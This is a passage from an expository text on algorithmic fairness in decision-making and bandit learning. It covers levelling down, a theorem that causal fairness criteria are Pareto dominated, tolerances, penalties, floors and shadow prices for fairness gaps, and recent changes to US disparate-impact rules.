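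Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits on datasets about income and credit. The standard reports gave only the difference between the groups, which hid that one group had become worse off. They also cite a finding that most fairness methods in computer vision made recall more equal by lowering average recall for every group. That result is closer to the choice between A and B, where both groups lose.

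The job site would level down in the first way if it adopted the mixed rule described earlier, which gives A to all women but only 23% of men. Compared with giving A to everyone, men would lose 0.20 and women would gain nothing.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call the underlying habit "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers adopt it through their choice of measure and seldom argue for it. They object that it harms people needlessly where performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and can stigmatise the group for whose sake others are made worse off. They also think it misses a chance to help disadvantaged people and is supported by few theories of justice. They would prefer a minimum standard for every group. They do not rule out levelling down altogether, but say developers rarely collect the evidence that could justify it.

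Equalising something else may not solve the problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers a rule that the same share of each group must reach some minimum level of welfare. An operator could satisfy this rule by lowering every group's share to the same level. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) proposes distributing the gains from a new policy about equally between groups. If the job site now runs B, switching to A would add 0.26 to men's success rate and 0.05 to women's. The rule would block this change even though both groups would gain.

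### Where the objection does not apply

The levelling-down objection does not apply to excluding D, which succeeds for 95% of men and 35% of women. If the site runs B instead, men lose 0.31 and women gain 0.25, so the change is redistribution. Anyone who gives women's gains more than 1.24 times as much weight as men's losses will prefer B.

Parfit discusses a similar choice between a world where half the people are at level 100 and half at 200, and a world where everybody is at 145. The second world has a lower average, but supporters of the Priority View can prefer it because the gains go to people who are worse off. A defender of B therefore doesn't have to value equality for its own sake.

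Parfit's numbers, however, describe how well off individuals are, whereas the site's numbers are success rates. Each user either finds a job or doesn't, and D succeeds for more users than B (65% against 62%). If everybody who fails is equally badly off, the Priority View applied to final results favours D. To favour B, supporters of the Priority View would have to count a better chance as a benefit in itself, or show that women are worse off in other ways. Broome's theory supports B more directly, because D gives people with equal claims very unequal chances.

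### A theorem about causally fair decisions

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causal fairness criteria can lead to outcomes that many different stakeholders all consider worse. They consider a college that can admit at most a fixed share of its applicants. A policy assigns each applicant a probability of admission based on observed features, such as race and a test score.

The researchers divide causal criteria into two families. The first concerns what would happen to applicants if the college admitted or rejected them, and the second concerns the influence of race on the decision.

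| Family | Criterion | Requirement in the college example |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of decisions | Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same for each race |
| Effects of decisions | Counterfactual equalised odds | Admission rates are the same for each race among those who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not |
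| Effects of decisions | Conditional principal fairness | Admission rates are the same for each race among applicants who match on selected features and on what would happen to them if admitted and if rejected |
| Effects of race | Counterfactual fairness | Changing an applicant's race, with everything it influences, would not change their chance of admission |
| Effects of race | Path-specific fairness | Changing race along the forbidden causal paths would not change the chance of admission |

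Stakeholders in the example want graduates and may also want diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

$$u_\lambda(x) = \Pr(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{applicant is in the target group}],$$

where the target group is one that the college may want to admit in greater numbers. The last factor is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The number λ, which is zero or more, measures a stakeholder's taste for diversity. The theorem covers other utilities too, provided that the stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and rank applicants of the same race in the same order.

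A policy is Pareto dominated if another feasible policy is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. It is strongly dominated if every stakeholder prefers the alternative. Policies that are not Pareto dominated form the Pareto frontier.

Every policy on the frontier admits applicants whose chance of graduating is above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. Suppose the college rejects an applicant with a 70% chance of graduating and admits one from the same group with a 50% chance. Swapping them would leave diversity unchanged and add 0.2 expected graduates, so all the stakeholders would want the swap. Such a swap is possible unless the college admits the applicants most likely to graduate within each group.

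With two groups, the college sets only two cut-offs. Under counterfactual equalised odds, the requirement for applicants who would graduate ties one cut-off to the other, and the limit on places then fixes both. The requirement for applicants who would not graduate could hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the mix of applicants would break it. Similar arguments apply to conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly Pareto dominated.

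"Almost every" here means that exceptions are possible but have probability zero, like a dart hitting the exact centre of a board. The theorem requires applicants' utilities to vary continuously, with no large groups sharing exactly the same utility. It does not give the size of the loss, so in some cases the better policy might add very few graduates.

Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding and can be compatible with the frontier. However, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it is incompatible when the target group has a lower average graduation rate and each group's graduation chances follow a certain common type of distribution. They also prove a version of the main theorem for ordinary equalised odds, which uses no counterfactuals, so the problem does not depend on causal reasoning.

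### The simulated college and the lottery

To illustrate the theorem, the researchers simulated 100,000 applicants competing for 50,000 places. One third belonged to the target group, whose members had on average fewer educational opportunities, weaker preparation and lower test scores. The model's equations imply average scores of about 51 for this group and 60 for the other. An applicant whose preparation was average for the target group had a 50% chance of graduating if admitted and 38% if rejected, since rejected applicants could study elsewhere.

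The researchers computed the best policy under each criterion for a stakeholder with λ = 1/4. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was to admit every applicant with probability 1/2, whatever their score. Path-specific fairness led to the same lottery when the researchers forbade only the path from race through educational opportunities directly to the test score.

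The lottery arises because nobody can tell exactly what an applicant would have scored had their race been different. Two people with the same score may have reached it through different combinations of preparation, coaching and luck. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. The proof has four steps:

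1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission, and call that chance p.
2. Had their race been different, their average chance must also have been p.
3. Nobody's chance is above p, so the average can equal p only if every score they might have had also carries a chance of p. If they might have had any score, everybody in the other group has a chance of p.
4. Every applicant in the first group would therefore have had a chance of p in the other group, so their actual chance must be p too.

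If the college also considers a trait that race does not influence, such as age, the fair policy may depend on that trait. The college could then admit people by age but not by test score, which supporters of counterfactual fairness are unlikely to want.

An exception arises when changing race would shift everybody's score by the same constant. Suppose that every applicant in the target group would have scored exactly nine points more in the other group. The college could then use cut-offs of 51 and 60, and no decision would change if the applicant's race did. Such a policy can lie on the frontier. In the insurance example of Kusner and colleagues, changing a driver's race likewise shifts the taste for red cars by exactly one unit, which is why the formula X − A could be both informative and fair.

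Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. A college could not easily check whether the shift is constant. In Silva's example of test scores, the exception holds when the correlation ρ between a person's two potential scores is 1, and no experiment can measure ρ. The same data could therefore fit a case where a fair policy can use cut-offs or one where it has to be a lottery.

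### How far the theorem reaches

All five criteria restrict decisions, whereas Gao and Feng restrict differences in reward. Running one algorithm for everybody on the job site is equivalent to the college's lottery, because no user's treatment depends on their traits. But it is much less wasteful, because the site can give everybody its best algorithm, while the college cannot admit everybody and so can treat all applicants alike only by ignoring who would benefit most.

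The lottery result also holds for a site that personalises its choice of algorithm and must satisfy decision fairness exactly. If sex influences every feature the site observes, and does so unpredictably enough that any profile could have been any other, all users must get the same mix of algorithms, so the site loses all the benefits of personalisation.

The theorem relies on equations that a tiny change in the data would break, but a constraint with a tolerance can still be met after such a change. B's gap of 0.04, for example, stays within a tolerance of 0.05 if men's success rate rises by 0.005. Small changes also don't affect whether another arm is better than B for both groups. A is better for both if it is available, and no arm is if the choice is among B, C and D. An "almost every" result therefore cannot hold for a short list of arms and a tolerance on the reward gap, but the operator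 can check whether an excluded arm would be better for every group.

A tolerance also weakens the lottery result. Suppose the college allows an applicant's actual chance of admission to differ by up to 0.05 from the counterfactual average. Suppose also that it sorts scores into bands, and that each applicant would have had at least a 10% chance of falling into any given band if they had been in the other group. The third step of the proof then shows only that chances in the other group are at most 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 below the highest chance, which leaves the college a lot of room to favour applicants with better prospects.

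The choice of utilities matters most for the philosophical dispute. The stakeholders in the college example care only about graduates and diversity. They don't include anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence admission, so a policy that every stakeholder rejects may still have defenders. The model assumes something close to Temkin's Slogan, because it gives fairness no weight apart from its effects on who gets in and who graduates. The theorem shows that satisfying the criteria means giving up some of what the stakeholders want, but people who value fairness for its own sake may accept that loss. The class of utilities also excludes anyone who would prefer an applicant from a poor school to a higher-scoring applicant of the same race with better prospects.

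### Changing the criterion or the goal

Later researchers have looked for standards that avoid these losses. In *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023) return to the same college example and propose a "no-worse-off" measure, which compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college did not exist. A range of policies on the Pareto frontier meet this standard, so the college can still choose how much weight to give diversity. But the world without the college may already be unfair, and an applicant who wants the college to correct for that may find the standard too weak.

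Asking for more kinds of fairness at once can make the losses larger. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) studies policies that satisfy both decision and outcome fairness. Suppose there are two groups and two options. Among people with features x, let b₁(x) be how much better the first group does than the second under the first option, and let b₂(x) be how much better the second group does than the first under the second option. If both groups must have the same probability π(x) of getting the second option, their expected outcomes are equal when

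$$\pi(x) = \frac{b_1(x)}{b_1(x) + b_2(x)}.$$

π is strictly between 0 and 1 only if one option favours one group and the other option favours the other group. The clinic with two drugs meets this condition. Each drug's cure rate is 0.3 higher for the sex it suits, so π is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Giving each patient a drug at random cures 65% of each group, while matching drugs to sex cures 80%, so the policy that is fair in both senses is worse for both men and women.

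Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather include goals such as diversity in the utility function and choose the policy with the highest expected utility. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, also want to change the goal instead of constraining the policy. They point out that a constraint implicitly changes the goal, as if every forbidden policy had a utility of minus infinity.

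Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers. That depends on hours worked, which parental leave reduces, so the employer gains by guessing from an applicant's age and gender who will take leave. If leave is the sensitive attribute, every policy based on the application is counterfactually fair, even one that relies on such guesses, because future leave does not influence the application. Jørgensen and colleagues would adjust the measure of working hours for parental leave, so that an employer who knew the quality of an applicant's work would gain nothing by also knowing about leave.

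Under this approach, the employer never has to choose a policy that is worse by its own revised standard. But someone still has to decide which features are legitimate grounds for a decision, as with path-specific fairness. On the job site, changing the goal would also mean deciding how much a gap of 0.25 should count against an algorithm that is better for both groups.

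## Constraints, tolerances, penalties and floors

How much A's gap should count depends on how the job site combines fairness with reward. The site could refuse any gap, accept small ones, subtract a penalty for each unit of gap, or guarantee each group a minimum. These rules pick different algorithms because they reflect different views of how much fairness matters. As before, A succeeds for 77.5% of users with a gap of 0.25, B for 62% with a gap of 0.04, and C for 50% with no gap.

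### Refusing any gap

A hard constraint at zero gives fairness absolute priority over reward. It suits people who regard equal prospects for men and women as a right that no benefit to others can override. The site then has to run C, which removes B's gap of 0.04 but leaves men 0.14 and women 0.10 worse off than under B.

Even someone who accepts that loss of reward has a practical problem, because no amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero. Gao and Feng require the gap to be strictly smaller than the tolerance, so a tolerance of zero would exclude every arm, including C.

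### Allowing a small gap

A tolerance still puts fairness before reward, but only for gaps larger than τ. The idea is that small gaps do not wrong anyone, or matter too little to justify removing them. At τ = 0.05, the site runs B.

This rule rejects an arm with a gap of 0.051 however much good the arm does, and it treats an arm with a gap of 0.049 as no less fair than C. It would also give a site no reason to shrink B's gap to 0.01, even if doing so meant losing only one successful search in 10,000.

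What a tolerance costs depends on whether every round has to comply or only the average over rounds. At τ = 0.10, a site that must comply in every round can use only B or C, so its expected reward is 0.62. If only the average gap counts, it can also use A some of the time. Suppose A gets a share p of the rounds and B gets the rest. The limit is then

$$0.25p + 0.04(1-p) \le 0.10,$$

so p can be as high as 0.06 / 0.21 = 2/7. The expected reward is 2/7 × 0.775 + 5/7 × 0.62, or about 0.664.

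The general method puts a price λ on the gap. Let arm i have expected reward μᵢ and gap gᵢ, and let pᵢ be its share of the rounds. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for maximising something under a limit, is

$$L(p,\lambda) = \sum_i p_i \mu_i - \lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i g_i - \tau\Big).$$

For a given λ, the site does best by using only the arms with the highest value of μᵢ − λgᵢ. It mixes A and B only if they tie, which happens when 0.775 − 0.25λ = 0.62 − 0.04λ. This gives a shadow price of λ = 0.155 / 0.21 ≈ 0.74, so loosening the tolerance by 0.01 lets the site help about seven more users in every 1,000. Below a tolerance of 0.04, the site mixes B and C, and the shadow price is 0.12 / 0.04 = 3. At 0.25 or above, the site can always use A, so loosening the tolerance further gains nothing.

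| Tolerance | Reward if every round must comply | Reward if only the average counts | Shadow price for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 (C) | 0.56 (half B, half C) | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 (B) | 0.627 (A in 1 round of 21, otherwise B) | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 (B) | 0.664 (A in 2 rounds of 7, otherwise B) | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.775 (A) | 0.775 (A) | 0 |

If every round must meet the tolerance, the reward rises in jumps as the tolerance is loosened. Loosening it from 0.05 to 0.24 leaves the reward unchanged, but loosening it further to 0.25 raises the reward by 0.155. A shadow price is therefore of little use unless the site can mix arms or has many to choose from.

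### Whether a lottery over unfair arms is fair

At τ = 0.10, the site could meet the average limit by running A two days a week and B on the other five. It could also randomly assign each user to A with probability 2/7 and to B otherwise. Both plans have an expected reward of 0.664, but users would have different grounds for complaint under each.

If the site draws separately for each user, a man has a 71.4% chance of success before the draw and a woman has a 61.4% chance. Everyone faces the same gap of 0.10, and both sexes have better prospects than under B. Under the weekly schedule, a woman who visits on one of the two days when A runs would have had a chance 0.25 higher as a man, and the smaller gap on the other five days doesn't help her. If working hours determine when people visit, the same women will face the larger gap every week.

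Even with individual draws, the lottery doesn't make A fair. The lotteries Broome defends give people with equal claims equal chances. This one only decides which algorithm a user gets, and men still have a better chance of finding a job. It reduces A's gap to 0.10, but using a lottery doesn't make a gap of that size acceptable if it wasn't already.

A lottery can do more when the unfair arms favour opposite groups. Suppose A had a mirror image that succeeded for 65% of men and 90% of women. If the site tossed a coin between the two for each user, everybody would have a 77.5% chance of success. Each arm's gap exceeds any plausible tolerance, yet before the toss nobody would gain by being of the other sex, and both sexes do far better than under B. The site therefore has to choose between averaging the signed gaps, which gives zero here, and averaging their sizes, which gives 0.25. Using the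 signs makes sense if each user gets a separate draw, but is much harder to defend if the site tosses one coin and keeps the chosen algorithm for years.

Whether to limit unfairness on average or in every round also depends on the kind of harm. If the harm builds up over many visits, as lost earnings do for a regular user, an average over rounds measures it reasonably well. Someone who applies for one mortgage or has one operation never benefits from the other rounds, so a limit on every round seems more appropriate.

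Violations also add up differently under the two standards. At τ = 0.10, each use of A exceeds the limit by 0.15 and each use of B stays 0.06 below it. With one user a day, the weekly schedule produces 0.30 of excess and 0.30 of unused allowance, which cancel under the average rule. Counting only the excesses gives a violation of 0.30 every week.

### Putting a price on the gap

The site can subtract a penalty instead of setting a limit, and choose the arm with the highest μᵢ − λgᵢ. Reducing the gap by one unit is then worth λ units of reward, whatever the other options are. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a weight of this kind for diversity. With their λ of 1/4, a stakeholder would give up one expected graduate to admit four more students from the target group.

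At a penalty of 0.74 per unit of gap, A and B both score about 0.59. A scores highest below that penalty, B between 0.74 and 3, and C above 3. These thresholds are the shadow prices again, because a site is willing to mix two arms only when they score equally. But a penalty of 0.74 doesn't exactly reproduce the tolerance of 0.10, because every mixture of A and B scores the same and the site has no reason to limit A to two rounds in seven.

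Rewriting the score shows what a penalty does to each group. If the groups are equal in size and men's success rate m is above women's rate w, the score is

$$\frac{m+w}{2} - \lambda(m-w) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\lambda\right)m + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\lambda\right)w.$$

When λ is below 1/2, gains for both sexes count in an arm's favour, but women's gains count for more. At exactly 1/2, men's success has no effect and the site maximises women's success. Above 1/2, greater success for men counts against an arm even when women lose nothing. A site needs a λ above 0.74 to prefer B to A, so any site that uses the penalty to choose B is counting men's success against an arm, which is what the levelling down objection criticises.

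A smaller penalty gives more attractive results. Among B, C and D, the site chooses B over D (which succeeds for 95% of men and 35% of women) at any penalty above about 0.05. With a penalty of 0.3, for example, it chooses A when A is available and B when the alternative is D. A tolerance of 0.05 excludes both A and D, so it cannot produce this result.

The drawback is that a penalty guarantees nothing to anybody. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the site must choose between B and an arm that succeeds for every man and half of all women. The other arm scores 0.65 and B scores 0.612, so the site chooses the other arm, accepting a gap of 0.5 and a success rate for women 0.10 lower than under B. People who regard the gap as a wrong won't be satisfied by a deduction from the arm's score, particularly since it doesn't compensate the women. λ is also hard to choose when the reward is revenue, because few people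 have a considered view of how many cents of profit a cent of unequal spending is worth.

Penalties can also miss good compromises if the site cannot mix arms. Suppose it has another algorithm, H, with an expected reward of 0.66 and a gap of 0.10. H is the best arm at a per-round tolerance of 0.10, but no penalty selects it, because it beats A only if λ is above 0.77 and B only if λ is below 0.67. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* describes this problem for policies that trade off two kinds of unfairness, and avoids it with the weighted Tchebycheff method, which finds each option's weighted shortfall from the ideal on each aim and picks the option whose larger shortfall is smallest. Here the ideal is a reward of 0.775 with no gap. With equal weights, the larger shortfall is 0.115 for H, 0.155 for B and 0.25 for A, so the site chooses H.

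### Floors and limits on privilege

A floor rule maximises the average reward while guaranteeing each group a minimum. It reflects the view that what matters is whether people have enough, not how they compare with others. With a floor of 0.55, the site can run A, which helps both sexes and gives women a success rate of 0.65, but it cannot run D, which seriously harms women.

Inequality above the floor, however, does not matter, so an arm that succeeded for 99% of men and 56% of women would pass. The site also has to decide what success rate is enough, which depends partly on what the available arms can achieve. A floor of 0.70, for example, would exclude A, B, C and D.

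Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, set a one-sided limit of a different kind. They consider a public body that can help only some people or institutions and wants the largest total benefit. Let z be the list of who gets help, aᵢ person i's actual group, xᵢ their other features and Yᵢ their outcome. For every person and every alternative group a′, they require

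$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i(a_i, z) \mid a_i, x_i] - \mathbb{E}[Y_i(a', z) \mid a_i, x_i] < \tau.$$

The left side is the person's "counterfactual privilege", which is how much better they do because of their group. The rule limits how much anyone gains from their group but not how much anyone loses from it.

In their housing example, a programme can pay for one of two people to move to a neighbourhood with better transport. The move would raise ten-year income by $150,000 for the person from the majority group but, because of discrimination, by only $100,000 for the person from a minority group. A programme that maximises total income pays for the majority person to move, even if that would lower the minority person's income by $10,000, for instance by depressing local property prices.

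Now suppose τ is $40,000. The majority person's privilege would be $50,000, so the programme has to pay for the minority person instead. That person would have gained $50,000 more as a member of the majority, but a one-sided rule allows this. A rule that limited the gap in both directions would forbid both payments, and nobody would move.

The one-sided rule makes less difference on the job site. If one algorithm serves everybody and men and women have the same mix of backgrounds, limiting men's and women's average advantages to τ each is the same as limiting the gap in both directions. The two rules differ when the decision-maker gives different people different things.

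Kusner and colleagues applied their rule to 345 New York high schools. In their scenario, the US Department of Education could pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of the schools and wanted as many students as possible to take college entrance exams. They classified each school by its largest racial group (Black, Hispanic or white), and their model let the effects of calculus courses, other advanced courses and counsellors differ by category. Students could also take courses at nearby schools, so a new teacher at one school could help students from others.

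Without a fairness limit, all 25 teachers went to majority-white schools. With τ at 0.046, they went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools, some in poorer areas such as the North Bronx. At 0.084, more went to majority-white schools and fewer to majority-Black ones, while the number going to majority-Hispanic schools stayed about the same.

These results depend heavily on the model. It has no variable for family income, so if white schools benefit more from calculus because their students are richer, the difference appears in the model as an effect of race. Whether that is a mistake depends on why their students are richer. A limit on privilege also isn't a floor, because it doesn't guarantee that any school gets anything.

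### The fairest of the efficient policies

In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) put Pareto efficiency before fairness, reversing the usual order. Their planner first discards every policy that is Pareto dominated in terms of the two groups' welfare, then picks the least unfair of the rest. They compare this to the medical principle "first do no harm". They have health and welfare programmes in mind, where they think it undesirable to make every group worse off for the sake of fairness.

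On the job site, A is better than B and C for both sexes. If the choice is among these three, only A remains after the first step, and its gap no longer matters. If the choice is among B, C and D, the site discards C, which is worse than B for both sexes. It then chooses B over D because B has the smaller gap.

Under the strict ordering, a small change in one group's success rate can reverse the planner's choice. Suppose a new algorithm succeeds for 95% of men and 61% of women. It is better than B for both sexes, so the planner must adopt it and accept a gap of 0.34, although women gain only 0.01. If it succeeded for 59% of women instead, neither algorithm would dominate the other, and the planner would have to choose B because it is fairer. Compared with the new algorithm, B would lower men's success rate by 0.31 and raise women's by 0.01.

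Viviano and Bradic find the efficient policies by maximising a weighted average of the two groups' welfare for every possible pair of weights. For example, B beats D when women's weight is above about 0.55. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* argues that weighted averages can miss efficient policies, just as penalties miss H. Allowing randomised policies helps, and Viviano and Bradic found that it enlarged the efficient set in their application.

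That application used data on 335 finalists, about a quarter of them women, for a North American programme that trained student entrepreneurs. The researchers looked for rules that would select at most 150 people. The outcome was whether a student worked in the start-up after the programme ended. The table gives their estimates for one set of applicant features.

| Rule for selecting students | Women | Men |
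|---|---|---|
| Highest average outcome, may use sex | 0.376 | 0.272 |
| Highest average outcome, may not use sex | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| The same, but women must benefit at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| Efficient rule with the most equal chance of selection | 0.433 | 0.208 |

The rule with two restrictions is worse for both sexes than the unrestricted rule, which supports Viviano and Bradic's main complaint about fairness constraints. Their own rule is not dominated, but it lowers the average outcome from about 0.30 to 0.27 because most of the finalists were men. With fewer than 100 women in the data, differences of this size may be partly noise.

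Viviano and Bradic consider it an advantage that nobody has to choose the groups' weights in advance, since any choice would be hard to justify to the public. But the rule in the last row still implies a weight of 0.92 for women. A man who lost his place might reasonably ask why that number is justified. If the answer is that it minimised the difference in selection rates, someone still has to explain why that difference is the right measure.

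Another proposed measure of unfairness is causal and based on envy. A woman envies men if she would do better with the features she would have had as a man and the treatment that men with those features receive, while still responding to treatment as a woman does. By this measure, A could be perfectly fair even though men do much better. If everybody gets A and sex affects success only directly, a woman would gain nothing from a man's features or treatment.

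### Limits on particular causal paths

An operator who objects to only some effects of the sensitive attribute can set a tolerance for those effects alone. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) does this for sequences of decisions. Its example is a child-welfare hotline whose staff decide whether to send a caseworker. Nabi et al. consider it clearly wrong for race to affect this decision directly, but possibly acceptable for race to affect it through behaviour that really does predict abuse.

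Their method has three steps:

1. Find the probability distribution closest to the historical records in which every forbidden effect lies within its limits. They call this a "fair world" and usually set the limits at zero.
2. Work out the policy with the highest expected reward in that world.
3. Apply the policy to real cases without using their recorded race and mediators, since these come from the actual, unfair world. The policy averages over the values these variables would have in the fair world, or draws values at random from it.

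The last step discards information, which lowers the reward. In a simulation with two successive decisions, the policy that generated the data had an expected reward of 4.82. The best unrestricted policies reached 7.22 and 7.62, depending on the learning method. The fair policies reached 6.10 and 6.27, a little over half of the unrestricted policies' improvement.

*Pragmatic Fairness* criticises the approach for learning a policy as if the forbidden effects had been switched off, without limiting the differences in outcome that remain. The hotline's decisions would meet the standard in the fair world, but families' actual outcomes could still be unequal. An operator who wants to know how large the gap will be under a new policy needs a limit on actual outcomes, like Gao and Feng's.

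Nabi and colleagues also show how much depends on the definition of reward. Using COMPAS records for 5,278 defendants, they gave a value of 1 to releasing someone who does not reoffend, −1 to detaining anyone and −θ to releasing someone who does reoffend. The best unrestricted policy then detains people whose risk of reoffending is above 2/(1 + θ), which is 67% at θ = 2 and 50% at θ = 3. For θ between 2 and 3, both the fair and the unrestricted policy would detain fewer people than the scores implied, and above 3 both would detain more, so the choice of θ may matter to a defendant at least as much as the fairness limits. The fair policy had a smaller racial gap in detention at most values of θ, but a gap remained because the researchers allowed race to have an effect through prior convictions.

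### Leaving room for error

The tolerance, τ, is the largest acceptable gap. A learner can only estimate each gap, so it may use a stricter limit, τ − κ, where κ is a tightness parameter. If the estimates are within 0.02 of the truth and the tolerance is 0.10, a learner that keeps the estimated gap below 0.08 will keep the true gap below 0.10.

The tightness parameter reduces reward, even though it has no moral content. If only the average gap counts, aiming at 0.08 instead of 0.10 lowers the expected reward by about 0.74 × 0.02, from 0.664 to 0.650. If every round must comply, the loss can be much larger. At a tolerance of 0.05 and a tightness of 0.02, the learner rejects B, whose gap of 0.04 exceeds the tightened limit of 0.03, and plays C instead. It loses 0.12 per round until it has enough data to reduce κ. Chen and colleagues show that tightening can bring a learner's cumulative violations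 down to zero with only a small increase in its regret bound.

Some methods add a margin in the opposite direction. Viviano and Bradic keep policies whose estimated welfare is slightly below the best, so that they are unlikely to discard one that is actually efficient. Loosening a limit in this way makes it less likely that an option is wrongly excluded, but more likely that one is wrongly accepted. When the limit is a fairness limit, wrongly accepting an option harms the people the limit is meant to protect, which is a good reason to tighten it.

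No margin is large enough if the data contain no information about the gap, as in the two situations with identical rewards that Huh and colleagues constructed. A learner in that position needs a different kind of data, because more reward data would not help.

### When no arm qualifies

Suppose the site can run only A or B and the tolerance is 0.03. Neither arm meets it, so there is no best fair arm. The probability that Gao and Feng's algorithm reports no fair arm then approaches 1 as the budget grows. A penalty would still select A or B, because it ranks every arm however large the gaps are.

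Doing nothing is also an option with consequences. If the arms and the attribute affect the reward additively, every arm has the same gap, and doing nothing may have it too. Refusing to act would then leave the gap unchanged and lose all the benefits. Kusner and colleagues conclude that in such cases the problem lies with the available interventions, which cannot reduce the gap, and that only better design in the real world can solve it.

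The site should first look for new arms, such as a version of A that works better for women. While it looks, it could run the arm with the smallest gap, or accept any arm whose gap is no larger than the gap would be if the site closed. Neither option makes the arm fair by the original standard, and the site should say so. Quietly raising τ until an arm passes would be worse, because τ would then no longer work as a limit.

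Sometimes the failure comes from imprecise estimates rather than from the arms. A conservative learner with little data will reject B even though its gap of 0.04 is within the tolerance of 0.05. The remedy is to collect more data, and redesigning the site's algorithms instead would waste effort.

### Who sets the tolerance

Gao and Feng do not specify a tolerance and say that it will depend on the platform and on social and economic conditions. A platform that sets its own tolerance has an incentive to choose one that its most profitable algorithm can meet. Nabi and colleagues expect policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public to help decide what is permissible. Users bear the consequences, so their views seem at least as relevant as those of the system's designers.

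Whoever sets the tolerance should see how much reward each choice would give up. Kusner and colleagues suggest computing the best plan for a range of tolerances and reporting the trade-off. For the site, this would show that reducing the average gap from 0.25 to 0.04 lowers reward by 0.74 units per unit of gap, and that removing the last 0.04 lowers it by four times as much per unit. Anyone who values a unit of gap at between 0.74 and 3 units of reward would stop at 0.04, so people with different views could agree on the same limit.

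The shadow price cannot justify a tolerance by itself, though, because it depends on which arms are available, not on how bad the gap is. If the site has B, C and D, moving from D to B gives up only about 0.05 units of reward per unit of gap removed, compared with 0.74 for moving from A to B. A gap of 0.10 is equally bad for women in both cases, but removing it gives up less reward in the first.

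Measurement error is another common reason for allowing a tolerance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the site could estimate B's gap to within about 0.04 either way, so it could not tell whether the true gap was zero or 0.08. It would need about 18,000 of each to reduce that margin to 0.01. A regulator has good reason not to punish a site for a gap that might be noise. This affects when to enforce a limit, but it does not make a real gap of 0.08 acceptable. If measurement error justified a looser limit, a site could get one by keeping poor records.

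### Legal benchmarks

The best-known numerical benchmark in US law is the four-fifths (80%) rule. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), federal guidance for employers published in the eCFR. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, agencies treat this as a sign of possible discrimination. Gao and Feng note that the rule is a guideline, not a legal test.

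The job site does not select applicants, but applying the rule's arithmetic to its success rates shows how the rule differs from a tolerance. Women's success rate is 72% of men's under A, 94% under B and 37% under D, so only B of these three would pass. Because the rule limits a ratio, the gap it allows depends on men's rate. If men's rate is 0.90, women's can be up to 0.18 lower. If men's rate is 0.02, a women's rate of 0.01 fails, although a gap of 0.01 would satisfy almost any tolerance.

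The rule also doesn't account for causes. In the earlier example where region influenced people's first language, the ratio of the two groups' success rates was 71%, so the algorithm would fail even though its counterfactual gap was zero. Algorithm E would pass because its group averages were equal, even though it gave every user a large individual gap. That the law "allows" a difference of one fifth is therefore not a good reason to choose a counterfactual tolerance of 0.20.

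Disparate impact law also uses a benchmark that is not a fixed number. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes how such cases have worked. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy causes a significant disparity, and the employer must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

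This last step resembles the search for a better arm, and its outcome depends largely on how good the alternative has to be. The US Justice Department now argues that the alternative must serve the employer's purpose equally well. By that standard B would not count as an alternative to A, because it helps far fewer users, but a version of A that succeeded for 90% of men and 86% of women would. The employer would have to adopt a fairer option only if it worked equally well, whereas a tolerance can require the site to give up reward.

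Federal support for disparate-impact rules has fallen sharply. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and McGuireWoods (2025) describes a Justice Department rule that removed it from the department's regulations under Title VI, the law on recipients of federal funds. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines are unconstitutional where they allow liability for unequal effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent, because they push employers towards decisions based on race. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department dropped its own rule for schools in July.

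OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since deleted references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Neither source reports a final rule.

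Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. According to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local laws, although federal agencies may give such cases lower priority.

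## Finding the best fair arm by screening out unfair ones

Once someone has set the tolerance, the job site still has to find out which arms meet it. Gao and Feng want the final chosen arm to be fair, whereas Huang and colleagues try to keep every decision fair during learning. Both methods screen out arms that look unfair, but they treat arms whose fairness is still uncertain differently.

### Which arm to compare with

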